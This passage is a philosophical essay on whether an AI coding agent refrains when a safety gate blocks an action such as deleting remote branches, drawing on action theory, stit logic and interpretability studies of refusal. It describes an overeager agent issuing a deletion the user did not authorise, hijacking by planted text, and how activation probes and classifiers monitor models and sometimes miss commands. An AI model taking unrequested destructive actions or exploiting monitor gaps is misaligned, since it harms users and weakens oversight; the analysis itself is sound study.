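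This standard is hard to apply to a product. The gate's block reflects a rule against deleting things the user did not name. Someone who thinks the whole system refrained will call that rule one of the system's commitments, and someone who disagrees will call it a rule in one component. This dispute does not arise in Mike's case, because Sripada could assume that both systems were Mike's.

The divided-mind account is also controversial. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) starts from a different multi-system model of the mind, based on computational models and neuroscience, and concludes that people cannot overcome their strongest desire in this way. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, whom Sripada criticises, accept that people control themselves in the moment but deny that they do so through an action. In their example, two friends eating cookies find themselves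 picturing the cookies as lumps of fat, and their desire for more fades. Such thoughts may come from a habit the person trained earlier. If either view is right, human self-control is less like a gate overruling a model than Sripada suggests. The habits Kennett and Smith describe look more like refusals trained into a model.

### One hand restraining the other

In anarchic hand syndrome, which follows brain damage, a patient's hand makes smooth, purposeful movements that the patient does not will. The hand may grasp nearby objects or interfere with what the other hand is doing. According to *Sense of agency in health and disease*, patients recognise the hand as their own but feel unable to control or stop it. Its movements respond to the surroundings and sometimes to spoken commands.

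Some patients with alien hand syndrome or a closely related condition physically restrain the hand. The review *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* describes a patient who held the right hand with the left and hid it under a blanket, and a 73-year-old woman who sat on hers.

If a patient's left hand keeps her right hand from grabbing a cup, she has restrained her hand, but it would be odd to say that she refrained from grabbing the cup, because the grab was never her own action. Brand's policeman also held his arm still, but he would have fired only if he had decided to shoot.

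Both of the patient's hands belong to one body, so sharing a body is not enough to make one part's restraint of another count as refraining. Her hands do not work together in the ordinary way. According to *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms*, the damage usually includes the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and impairs communication between them. Similarly, a company can put a model and a gate into one product with one name, while the gate still only holds the model back.

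The relationship between the parts may also change over time. Sugawara, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Case report*, describe a 72-year-old woman whose right hand compulsively grasped objects and handled tools after a stroke. They mention a few earlier reports in which patients' neuropsychological scores improved while the patients had to restrain the hand. If the restraint helped, holding a hand down could eventually help a patient regain control of it, though these patients might have recovered anyway.

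### The trader and the compliance desk

Organisations are made of parts that are agents themselves. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has beliefs and aims and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. They hold that the group is responsible for what it does only if it also faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options on the evidence, and controls which option it takes.

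A group can fail to be consistent even if all its members are. Suppose a trading firm buys a bond only if the client has authorised the purchase and the purchase is within the firm's risk limit. Three partners vote:

| | Did the client authorise it? | Is it within the limit? | Should the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

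Each partner is consistent, but by its own rule the majority should have voted to buy. The firm therefore needs a procedure for reaching a consistent position. For example, it could vote on the first two questions and let those answers determine the decision. It would then buy the bond, although two of the three partners think it shouldn't.

Claude Code has a similar conflict when the classifier blocks the deletion. The model acted as if the user had authorised deleting the branches, but the classifier flagged the deletion as unauthorised. The block prevents the deletion, but the two components may still have conflicting assessments of what the user authorised. If the model changes its plan in response to the denial, the product at least starts to act on a single assessment.

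Suppose a trader at the firm enters an order for twice the permitted amount, and the compliance desk cancels it before it reaches the market. It can be true both that the firm refrained from buying the bond and that its compliance desk prevented the trader from exceeding his limit. Similarly, someone can accept the component argument's conclusion that the gate only prevented something and still hold that the whole system refrained.

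Whether the firm refrained depends on how the order fits into its decisions. If every order is a proposal until compliance releases it, the trader knows this, and compliance tells him why it said no, then the order was a step in the firm's decision, and the firm decided against buying. But if an outsider entered the order with the trader's stolen password, the firm was never considering the purchase and only caught an intruder. If the firm's controls miss the order and the exchange rejects it, the firm hasn't refrained, because the exchange is not part of the firm.

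Anthropic lists overeagerness and hijacking by planted text among the reasons an agent might issue a dangerous command. An overeager model is like the trader who exceeds his limit while trying to make money for the firm, and a hijacked model is more like the outsider with a stolen password. A record of the block does not distinguish the two cases, so it does not establish whether the system decided against an action or caught an intruder.

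### Five tests of integration

These comparisons suggest five tests for whether a set of parts is integrated enough to refrain as a whole:

- The parts share ends. An anarchic hand behaves as if it had goals, but they are not the patient's.
- The parts have access to each other's reasons. A compliance officer can ask the trader why he wants the bond, and the trader can ask why he can't have it.
- A block leads to lasting adjustment. Participants in stop-signal experiments slow down when they expect to have to stop, and a trader who has had an order cancelled learns where the limit is.
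- A single point answers for the result. We can ask the dieter why she didn't order the pie, and a firm can appoint someone to explain a cancelled order.
- Membership is stable. A person can't swap out the part of her brain that restrains her, and a firm can replace its compliance officer while keeping the post and its rules.

An agent can partly fail some of these tests. People often misunderstand their own reasons, for example, and firms reorganise. Access to reasons and lasting adjustment seem to matter most for refraining, because without them a block stops the action but doesn't change the part that started it.

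Developers can build restraint into a product in several ways. The table applies the tests to four of them.

| | Classifier blind to the model's reasoning | Second copy of the model as judge | Classifier that reads the model's activations | Refusal trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ends | Partly: both work from the user's requests | Largely the same training, but a different task | Partly: the classifier only looks for harm | Yes, if training was consistent |
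| Access to reasons | Little: the model usually gets only a rule's name | As much as the developer passes between them | One way: the model receives nothing | No separate part to inform |
| Lasting adjustment | For the rest of the session | Only if the model receives the verdict | None in the model | Lasting, but from training rather than a block |
| A single point that answers | The user, after repeated denials; otherwise the company | The company, unless the developer assigns someone | The company | The model can give reasons; the company answers for them |
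| Stable membership | Low: users can switch the gate off | Low: the developer can replace the judge | Higher: the probe fits one model | High, until someone retrains the model |

### Separate classifiers and second copies

Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic's tests supported this design. The classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Auto mode's design fails part of an integration test because greater integration made the classifier less effective.

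The denial message makes the arrangement somewhat more like a compliance desk, because the model learns which rule it broke and can change its plan for the rest of the session. But the denial does not retrain the model, so it may issue the same command in a new session unless someone has added a warning to the project's instructions. In this respect the model is poorly integrated into the system, like a trader who has to relearn his limit every morning.

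The system's membership can also change during a task, because an agent can delegate work to other agents. The second agent treats the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so Anthropic has the classifier check the task when it is delegated. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results instead of withholding them, and the first agent must then decide what to do.

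A developer could instead have a second copy of the model judge what the first one proposes. If the second copy blocks an action, it doesn't follow that the model has stopped itself, because two copies running separately do not automatically share anything that either one works out during a task. Similarly, if one identical twin stops the other from robbing a bank, neither twin has refrained from robbing it.

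Whether the copies exchange reasons matters more. A judge that only returns "blocked" is a guard, even if its weights are identical to the model's. If the judge reads the model's reasoning, explains its doubts and gets a revised plan in reply, the exchange begins to resemble one person thinking something over. It also has some of the same weaknesses. For example, the judge could accept the model's rationalisations, as people often accept their own.

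### Classifiers that read the model's activations

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for *Constitutional Classifiers++* is physically closer to the model than either a separate classifier or a second copy, because it works on the model's own internal activations. As the model processes each token, the probe takes activations from every layer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the probability that an exchange is harmful is

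p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. A running average across tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw scores:

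final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score, which is further from zero, outweighs the probe's. When the two scores are equally far from zero, the probe's counts for slightly more. In a month of shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

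The probe also adds something the separate classifier lacks. On a set of attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the activations that the probe reads to Claude's "gut intuitions", which may register that a request seems harmful before the model has formulated an answer. If this is right, the system blocks an answer partly because of something in the model that already counted against answering, which sounds a lot like a person heeding her own misgivings.

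However, the current probe is less like a gut feeling than this comparison suggests. A person's gut feeling can change what she does, but the probe shows only that a simple formula can extract information about harm from the activations, not that the model uses this information when it writes. The probe also sends nothing back to the model. If an engineer removed it, the model would write the same answer, and nothing would cut it off. Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic both suggest future work on feeding classifier signals into the generation process.

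An experiment on people shows how such feedback can let someone stop an action. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a study by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which participants earned points by pressing a floor button with a foot before a red light came on. A computer trained on their brain activity detected when they were about to move and turned on the light to stop them. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, participants could cancel the movement only if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it began.

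The computer read the participants' brain activity, but the participants did the stopping, so it is natural to say that they held back. If the computer had instead used the same brain activity to lock the button, a participant who stamped on it would not have refrained from anything. Anthropic's activation-reading classifier works like the lock, because it reads the model's activations but does the blocking itself.

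Other designs differ in how much they share with the model. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also applies one set of weights to the activations at each position, then averages the results over the whole text. Anthropic has also tested classifiers that share most of their layers with the original model and retrain only the final layers to detect harm. Such a classifier processes the text much as the model does before producing its own verdict. These classifiers are still closer to the lock than to the light, because sharing layers does not by itself let the model respond to that verdict.

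### Refusal trained into the model

When training has made a model likely to refuse, the same network that could have written the harmful answer writes the refusal, so the developer doesn't need to connect a separate part to restrain it. The model can also take its refusal into account later in the conversation, because the refusal is part of the text it reads. Of the four designs, this is the closest to a person who refrains. The model itself is a good candidate for what refrained, so there is no need to say that the whole system did.

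The developer chose and trained these habits, whereas people partly train their own, but this difference does not seem decisive. Children learn restraint from their parents, and we still say that the children refrain. A greater difficulty is that a trained refusal may be as crude as a reflex. If a model refuses every request that contains a certain word, including requests for safety advice, its refusal depends on the word rather than on the harm. Such a refusal is not intentional merely because it comes from inside the model, just as a sneeze is not intentional merely because it involves the whole body.

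### Whether any collection of parts could refrain

One objection to treating a model and its gate as one agent is that any collection of things might then count as one. A bank robber and the guard who stops him would together have refrained from robbing the bank. A coding agent and a remote server that rejects its delete command would together have refrained from deleting the branches, even though different companies run them and neither was designed with the other in mind. The description would fit every blocked action, so it would not tell us anything about who refrained.

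The reply is that integration comes in degrees, and these collections have very little of it. The robber and the guard have opposing goals and part once the robbery fails. The agent and the server may exchange an error message, but nobody is responsible for the two of them together. A firm with a working compliance desk is much more integrated, and an ordinary person is more integrated still. Refraining can have clear cases as well as borderline ones, just as we can tell children from adults even though there are teenagers.

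Claude Code with auto mode falls somewhere between the guard and the compliance desk. If the model only issues the command and the gate blocks it, the gate resembles a guard stopping a stranger, although the gate and the model are more closely connected than most guards and strangers. If the model then reads the denial, understands why the deletion was a problem and asks the user which branches to remove, the components have started to work together. The case for saying that the whole system refrained is therefore stronger when the model is stopped and then stops itself than when it is only stopped. An output classifier that ends the answer without giving the model any feedback remains close to the guard, even if it reads the model's activations.

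People may still draw the boundary wherever it suits them. A company could credit its product with refraining whenever a gate works, and blame the model alone whenever the gate misses something. This is inconsistent with the human comparison. If Mike gets the credit for staying on the sofa, the urge to run was also his, and if he had run, we would say that Mike ran. Likewise, if Claude Code as a whole refrained from deleting the branches, it also had the impulse to delete them, and when the gate misses such a command, Claude Code as a whole deletes the branches.

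## Holding back when the action would have been blocked anyway

In the backed-up case, the model asks the user before it deletes any remote branches, and the gate would have blocked the deletion if the model had attempted it. It seems natural to say that the model refrained. But refraining requires ability, and this leads to a puzzle:

1. An agent can refrain only from what it is able to do.
2. The gate would have blocked any attempt, so the model was not able to delete the branches.
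3. So the model did not refrain from deleting them.

The conclusion is odd because the gate did nothing. The model asked the same question, for the same reasons, as it would have without a gate. If the conclusion is right, adding a reliable gate reduces the number of things the model refrains from without changing anything the model does.

One could argue that an AI still refrains from a blocked action if it has the general ability to perform it, which the block leaves intact. Philosophers have tested this idea on human cases, mostly by asking what a bystander is responsible for when he could not have helped.

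### Sharks, Penned-in Sharks and Sloth

In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discussed a man called John, who sees a child struggling in the water. John believes that he could save the child, but he can't be bothered, and the child drowns. The cases differ in what would have happened if he had acted differently:

- Sharks: Unknown to John, sharks are patrolling the water and would have eaten him before he reached the child.
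- Penned-in Sharks: The sharks are in a pen. A man who wants the child to drown would have released them if John had jumped in.
- Sloth: There are no sharks. Someone is monitoring John's thoughts, and would have stopped him from deciding to save the child if he had seriously considered it.

In all three cases, John knows how to swim but could not have saved the child. In a fourth case, Hero, Matthew saves the child, unaware that someone monitoring his thoughts would have made him do so if he had seriously considered walking on. Hero follows a pattern that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided.

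A gate that reviews commands is most like the man with the pen, because it acts only after the model has issued a command. A server that rejects every deletion is more like the loose sharks. A monitor that read the model's activations and steered it away from the deletion before the model settled on a plan would correspond to Sloth.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, and Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, disagree with Fischer and Ravizza about some of these cases. The table shows whether, on each account, John is responsible for not saving the child, or Matthew for saving him.

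| Case | Fischer and Ravizza | Clarke | Swenson's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks | No | No | No |
| Penned-in Sharks | Yes | No | No |
| Sloth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hero | Yes | Yes | No |

All of them excuse John in Sharks even though he can swim, so having a general ability does not seem to be enough for responsibility. Clarke adds that John may still be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying.

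Fischer and Ravizza separate the first two cases by testing whether John could have made a difference. They imagine him jumping in, but rule out any other event that would start a new chain leading to the child's death. Releasing the sharks would start such a chain, so when the sharks are penned, the pen stays shut and John reaches the child. In Sharks, they are already loose, so he would not reach the child.

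Clarke replies with a case in which nobody is watching the pen, but the sharks would have broken out when John's splashing excited them. This case seems no different from Sharks, and he doesn't see why it should matter whether a man or a shark opens the gate.

Swenson discusses a repair by the philosopher Jeremy Byrd, who would hold fixed only the choices of rational agents. By this standard, the backed-up model could deserve credit for the branches' survival if a human reviewer had been ready to block the command, but not if a fixed rule would have blocked it. It seems odd that, with auto mode, the model's credit would depend on whether the classifier is a rational agent. Swenson's own objection is that John's responsibility in Sloth would not change if an unsuspected phobia, rather than a person, had been ready to stop him from deciding to help.

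### Credit for not trying

Clarke proposes a simpler condition. An agent is responsible for omitting to do something only if he could have done it had he intended to. If John had intended to save the child, the sharks would have stopped him, whether they were already loose or had to be released. In Sloth, nothing would have stopped him once he intended to save the child, because the monitor acts only before he forms that intention.

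Clarke discusses a case, Flat Tire, that closely resembles the backed-up case. A small-time criminal sees a rich man in a Mercedes with a flat tyre and is tempted to rob him, but decides not to. Neither man knows that the Mafia has hidden drugs in the car, or that five thugs would have killed anyone who attempted a robbery. Clarke holds that the criminal may be responsible for not trying to rob the driver, but is not responsible for not robbing him. Similarly, the backed-up model would get credit for not trying to delete the branches, but no credit for not deleting them. Zimmerman drew the same distinction in the case of the man fastened to his rocking chair.

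Clarke's condition depends on how the obstacle would have behaved. A man who stays in a room isn't responsible for not leaving if the door would have locked as he tried to leave, but he is responsible if the door was locked and would have opened for him. So if the gate would have passed the delete command to the user, and the user would have approved it, the model could have deleted the branches and can get credit for not deleting them. Clarke makes an exception for people who create their own obstacles, such as someone who released the sharks the day before. A model that had written the blocking rule would fall under this exception.

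Clarke's fuller account also requires that the agent had the power to intend the action. If training had left a model unable to intend to delete shared branches, the model would get no credit for not deleting them, whether or not there was a gate.

These are conditions for responsibility, and an agent might refrain without being responsible for refraining. But Clarke also suggested in his 2014 book that John may not even intentionally omit to save the child in Sharks, because he would have failed whatever he intended. If that is right, the backed-up model did not refrain from deleting the branches, and the puzzle's conclusion is true.

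Swenson objects that Clarke treats actions and omissions differently without explaining why. Suppose Jones votes for candidate A, unaware that a chip in his brain would have made him vote for A if he had formed any other intention. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible for voting for A. Swenson argues that Jones must then also be responsible for refraining from voting for B, because he knew that voting for A meant not voting for B. On Clarke's condition, Jones is responsible for voting for A but not for refraining from voting for B.

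Swenson's objection does not apply to the backed-up model. He limits his principle to agents who have both of the relevant abilities or lack both. Jones lacked both, since he could neither vote for B nor avoid voting for A. The backed-up model could not delete the branches, but it could have avoided asking the user by issuing the command. It is therefore consistent to credit the model for asking but not for the absence of a deletion, even though it knew that asking meant not deleting.

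Swenson argues more broadly that no principled difference separates the cases in the table. If John is not responsible in Sharks, then he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks or in Sloth either, and Matthew is not responsible for the rescue in Hero. In each case, something makes the outcome inevitable without helping to bring it about. Anyone who ignores the monitor in Hero because such factors never matter should also ignore the sharks, and blame John in Sharks. Swenson prefers to keep the verdict that John is not responsible in Sharks, partly because that case is more realistic, and to doubt that Matthew is responsible in Hero.

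When a model holds back from an action that a gate would have blocked, the gate is an idle factor because it never has to act. If idle factors never affect credit, the model deserves as much credit as it would with no gate. If they can, it may deserve credit only for not trying. The two views therefore disagree about credit for the outcome. On both views the model did not try, which is the more useful fact for predicting what would happen if the gate failed.

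### Two catchers and a wall

A related question is whether the model's restraint saved the branches. According to Collins, Hall and Paul in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, the effect in standard examples of causation would not have happened without the cause. The model's restraint fails this test in the backed-up case, because the branches would have survived without it.

But some obvious causes fail that test too. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* gives an example in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although the bottle would have broken without it. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing a chain of events from cause to effect, each depending on the one before. The flight of Suzy's rock provides such a chain. When a model holds back, however, no such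 chain leads from the model to the branches, which stay where they are.

Collins's 2000 paper *Preemptive Prevention* is about acts of prevention that had a backup. In one example, someone catches a ball heading for a window, and a second catcher standing behind would have caught it if the first had missed. The first catcher still seems to have prevented the window from breaking. This seems much less true if the backup is a solid brick wall, because the window never seems to have been in danger. Collins's explanation is that a person could easily fail to catch a ball, whereas it is far-fetched to imagine the wall failing to stop it.

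By this reasoning, a model that refrains from deleting branches has a better claim to have saved them if its backup is a classifier that misses 17% of such commands than if it is a rule that always blocks them. The comparison is not exact, because the first catcher stops a ball already in flight, while the model never starts a deletion. The catcher is more like a gate that blocks a command the server would also have rejected.

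The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued that this kind of difference matters because, as Swenson explains her view, an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, but an omission cannot. On that view, the catcher could have saved the window, but the model could not have saved the branches merely by not deleting them. Swenson replies with Frankfurt's example of Stanley, who is alone in a room and deliberately keeps still for five minutes. Unknown to him, someone would have stopped him if he had tried to move. It still seems that Stanley caused the room to be free of movement by not moving.

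### Try or hold, block or allow

The puzzle depends partly on what the model could have guaranteed. Logicians study such guarantees with stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which each party's choice narrows down the possible outcomes. In *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, Bentzen (2009) also includes "factors" such as the wind or a door, whose alternatives work like choices but involve no intention, and a gate can be a factor in this sense.

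| | Gate set to block | Gate set to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries to delete | Branches survive (stopped case) | Branches deleted |
| Model holds back | Branches survive (backed-up case) | Branches survive (held-back case) |

The columns show what the gate would do with a delete command, since it does nothing until one arrives.

John Horty and Nuel Belnap set out the deliberative version of the logic in *The deliberative stit* (1995). A party sees to it that φ if φ is true in every outcome compatible with the party's choice and false in some other possible outcome. Because of the second condition, a party does not count as seeing to something that was already settled. In an example from *Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, a student does not see to it that it rains if it is going to rain whatever she does.

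Let [a]φ mean that a sees to it that φ, and let ◇ mean "in at least one possible outcome". Then a refrains from seeing to it that φ when

¬[a]φ ∧ ◇[a]φ.

In words, a does not see to it that φ, but could. This is the deliberative counterpart of the formula based on von Wright's definition. The course notes prove that it is equivalent to [a]¬[a]φ, the deliberative counterpart of the formula based on Brand's definition.

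Let m be the model, D the deletion of the branches and T the model issuing the command. If the model issues the command, the branches are deleted only if the gate allows it. The model therefore cannot guarantee the deletion, so ◇[m]D is false and the model cannot refrain from D. But it can guarantee T, because issuing the command is up to the model, so when it holds back, it refrains from T. The gate can't guarantee the deletion either, because allowing commands has no effect if the model never issues one, so the gate also cannot refrain from D.

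This result agrees with the component argument about the stopped case, and with Clarke and Zimmerman about the backed-up case. But it implies that the model did not refrain from D in the held-back case, where nothing would have blocked D. That seems too strict, since people refrain from many actions they could not have guaranteed would succeed. A man who puts away his gun refrains from shooting his rival, even if the gun might have jammed.

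One remedy is to hold the gate's setting fixed, as the puzzle's second step does. In the column where the gate allows commands, trying guarantees the deletion, so a model that holds back refrains from the deletion. In the column where the gate blocks commands, no deletion is possible, so the model refrains only from trying.

### Who sees to it that the branches survive

The model can guarantee that the branches survive, even though it cannot guarantee that they are deleted. If it holds back, the branches remain whatever the gate's setting, and they would have been deleted in another cell of the table. The model therefore sees to it that ¬D, which Bentzen calls preventing D. In this logic, the model can prevent the deletion without refraining from it.

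When it is set to block, the gate also guarantees that the branches survive. Only the gate ensures this in the stopped case, only the model does in the held-back case, and both do in the backed-up case. Bentzen calls the backed-up case overdetermination and argues that it does not free either party from responsibility.

Bentzen applies the same reasoning to John Locke's story of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He holds the man responsible for staying, because the man's choice guaranteed that he would stay and the door might have been unlocked. Clarke reaches the opposite verdict about a man whose door would have locked as he tried to leave.

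Bentzen counts an unlocked door among the ways the situation could have gone, whereas Clarke keeps the door locked and asks what would have happened if the man had tried it. Bentzen takes a similar view of an example by Peter van Inwagen, in which a man sees an assault and decides not to phone the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. Van Inwagen thinks the man is obviously not responsible for failing to call the police, but Bentzen thinks he is.

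If the gate is a fixed rule that could not have let the command through, the table loses its second column. The branches then survive in every possible outcome, so neither the model nor the gate sees to it that they survive. This matches the intuition about the wall, where the window was never in danger. Whether the backed-up model gets credit for the branches' survival therefore depends on whether we treat the gate's failure as a real possibility, which the logic does not determine.

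The logic also does not show which party kept the action from happening. In the backed-up case, it gives the model and the gate the same status, although the model asked a question and the gate did nothing. Streit notes in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* that stit logics cannot represent causal reasoning as fully as structural causal models can.

### The model and the gate as a group

Stit logic also covers groups. A group's choice combines its members' choices, so each cell of the table is one possible choice by the model and the gate together. If the model tries and the gate allows it, the group guarantees the deletion and so sees to it that D. In the other three cells, including the stopped case, the group could have seen to it that D but does not, so it refrains by the definition above.

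This reasoning seems to support the view that the whole system refrained when the gate blocked the command. But it also applies to any parties whose choices together settle an outcome, including the bank robber and the guard. In the course notes, a great seminar takes place only if a student studies and a professor prepares. If the student slacks off, the same reasoning implies that the two together refrained from bringing about a great seminar, even though the professor prepared.

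A group can also include members that make no difference to the result. If the model and the gate together guarantee something, so do the model, the gate and an unrelated person. Bentzen calls such extra members free riders. The definitions do not require the members to share a goal or know about each other. Belnap and Perloff write in *In the realm of agents* that they "minimized reference to intention" when they extended the logic to joint agency. We can use the logic to show that the model and the gate jointly control the deletion, but not that they form one agent.

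Bentzen proposes a stricter definition, on which a group refrains only if it does not see to the thing and no smaller part of the group has prevented it from doing so. In his example, a father tells a friend that the family refrained from buying a car, and his son objects that the father decided it alone. Bentzen sides with the son. In the stopped case, the gate alone prevented the deletion, so the model and the gate did not refrain as a group. They don't refrain as a group in any cell of the table, because whenever the branches survive, the model's holding back or the gate's setting was enough by itself to prevent the deletion.

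The stricter definition excludes free riders and vetoes, but a group can still meet it without being an agent. Suppose two friends want to meet in a town with two cafés, and they go to different ones by mistake. Together they could have guaranteed a meeting, and neither alone prevented it, since the other could have come to the same café. By Bentzen's definition, they jointly refrained from meeting, although both wanted to.

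### A gate that waits and sometimes misses

Stit logic usually assumes that the parties choose independently, so every combination of choices is possible. The table satisfies this assumption only because its columns are settings. A real gate acts after the model, and only if the model issues a command. We can represent this with a tree instead of a table.

If the model holds back, no command reaches the gate, so only the model sees to it that the branches survive. The backed-up case then no longer involves overdetermination. If the model issues the command, the gate can either block it or let it through, and letting it through would then guarantee the deletion. The gate can therefore see to it that D, so when it blocks the command, it refrains from seeing to it that D.

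This seems to contradict the component argument, which holds that stopping another's act is prevention rather than refraining. But stit logic does not distinguish between doing something and letting it happen, so even the bank guard refrains from bringing about the robbery when he stops a robber he could have let through.

How a missed command affects the result depends on how we describe the gate's choice. If the gate chooses whether to approve a command, a miss just means that it allowed the command, and the results stay the same. If the gate chooses only whether to review commands, and luck determines whether the review catches a dangerous one, then luck is a further factor, like the wind in Bentzen's example of an assassin's shot. Reviewing then no longer guarantees anything, so even when the gate stops a command, nobody has seen to it that the branches survive. A model that holds back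 still guarantees their survival.

By the first definition of group refraining, the model and the gate can refrain from seeing to it that the branches disappear even when the model deletes them. Suppose the model issues the command, the gate reviews it but fails to catch it, and the branches disappear. The model and the gate did not guarantee this outcome, because the review might have caught the command. They could have guaranteed it if the gate had skipped the review, so they count as having refrained. This is not what people usually mean by refraining, because in the logic an outcome can still happen when someone refrains from guaranteeing it.

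In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, Broersen (2011) replaces guarantees with chances of success. He defines an attempt as the choice that gives the agent the best chance of bringing something about, however small, so buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot. If a gate misses 17% of delete commands, issuing one gives a 17% chance of deletion, while asking the user gives none until the user agrees. Issuing the command is therefore an attempt to delete the branches, even though it will probably fail.

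By holding back, the backed-up model lowered the chance of losing the branches from 17% to zero, which is also a rough measure of what it contributed. With a gate that never missed, holding back would not have changed that chance. It is less clear whether a 17% chance is high enough to say that the model refrained from the deletion itself, rather than only from attempting it. Someone who decides against buying a lottery ticket has refrained from trying to win the jackpot, but it would be strange to say that she refrained from winning it. However, a marksman who hits his target five times out of six does refrain from hitting it when he lowers his rifle.

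Broersen's probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. In his example, someone tries to open a door, unaware that a person on the other side is holding it shut. Suppose, similarly, that the model thinks there is only a 10% chance that a gate is in place, and that such a gate would miss 17% of delete commands. It would then put its chance of success at

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.917.

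A model that holds back from an action it thinks it could almost certainly carry out is giving something up, and it decides much as it would with no gate. A model that is certain of being blocked may instead hold back because trying would be pointless. Both models ask the user and leave the branches alone, but only the first has shown that it would do so when it expected to succeed.

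## Experiments on models that hold back or are stopped

A model may hold back for its own reasons or because it expects a gate to block it. To find out which, researchers can examine its activations, test it without a gate, or change whether it expects to be blocked and see if it acts differently.

### How models represent refusal

To find refusal inside a model, researchers compare prompts it should decline with prompts it should answer. They average the model's activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction in activation space. Earlier work had found a single direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests, and adding this direction to the activations made models refuse even harmless ones.

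In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated this for 11 sets of prompts, which models decline for different reasons. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and some asked for things a language model cannot do. The resulting directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Without the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

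Refraining requires ability, so a model that declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer has not refrained. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared "I can't" refusals with "I won't" refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: an unanswerable request, an unsafe request, and an acceptable version of each. In all six models they tested, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. The differences emerged mainly in later layers, where "I can't" refusals resembled uncertainty and "I won't" refusals resembled safety policy.

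Son and colleagues conclude that a shared process first commits the model to refusing, and later features specify the reason. If so, an early sign that a model is about to refuse is not evidence that it is refraining, because the same sign also appears before a model says "I can't".

A model can also detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text online, but 43.9% in those with the least. The lower rate might mean that the models failed to detect the harm, or that they detected it but didn't refuse.

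Aziz and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first group of languages and scored requests in the others by how far their activations pointed along it. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests, even in languages where the models answered most of the harmful ones. But harmful requests scored lower than in the first group, so fewer reached the level at which models usually refuse. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals, though not all.

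The checklist for refraining requires an intention to hold back, and a model can have information about harm without that intention. If an output classifier cuts off a dangerous answer, we can't credit the model with restraint just because its activations represented the danger. The checklist also requires the agent to be aware that it could act, which none of these three studies measured.

### Separating the model's refusals from the guard's

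When a product has both a guard and a model that can refuse, published safety figures usually add their refusals together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted them separately. Their guard replaced the model's answer with a fixed message, and the model never received a blocked prompt, so each refusal had exactly one source. They calculated

guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals).

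In one test of 100 prompts, the guard blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the rest, so the guard accounted for 45% of the 62 prompts that were blocked or refused. With the same guard and models, this share ranged from 0% to 99% depending on what the guard was given to check. The 99% figure came from giving the guard information it would not have in real use.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two guards in front of the same model. The system refused all 100 prompts with the first guard and 91 with the second, so users would have seen nearly everything refused either way. The first guard had blocked 99 of the prompts, while the second had blocked none, so the model had made all 91 refusals in the second case.

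The share measures which component refused, not what the model would have done alone. In the 99% setting, the guard blocked 98 prompts, so only two reached the model, which refused about one. The model might also have refused many of the 98 if they had reached it.

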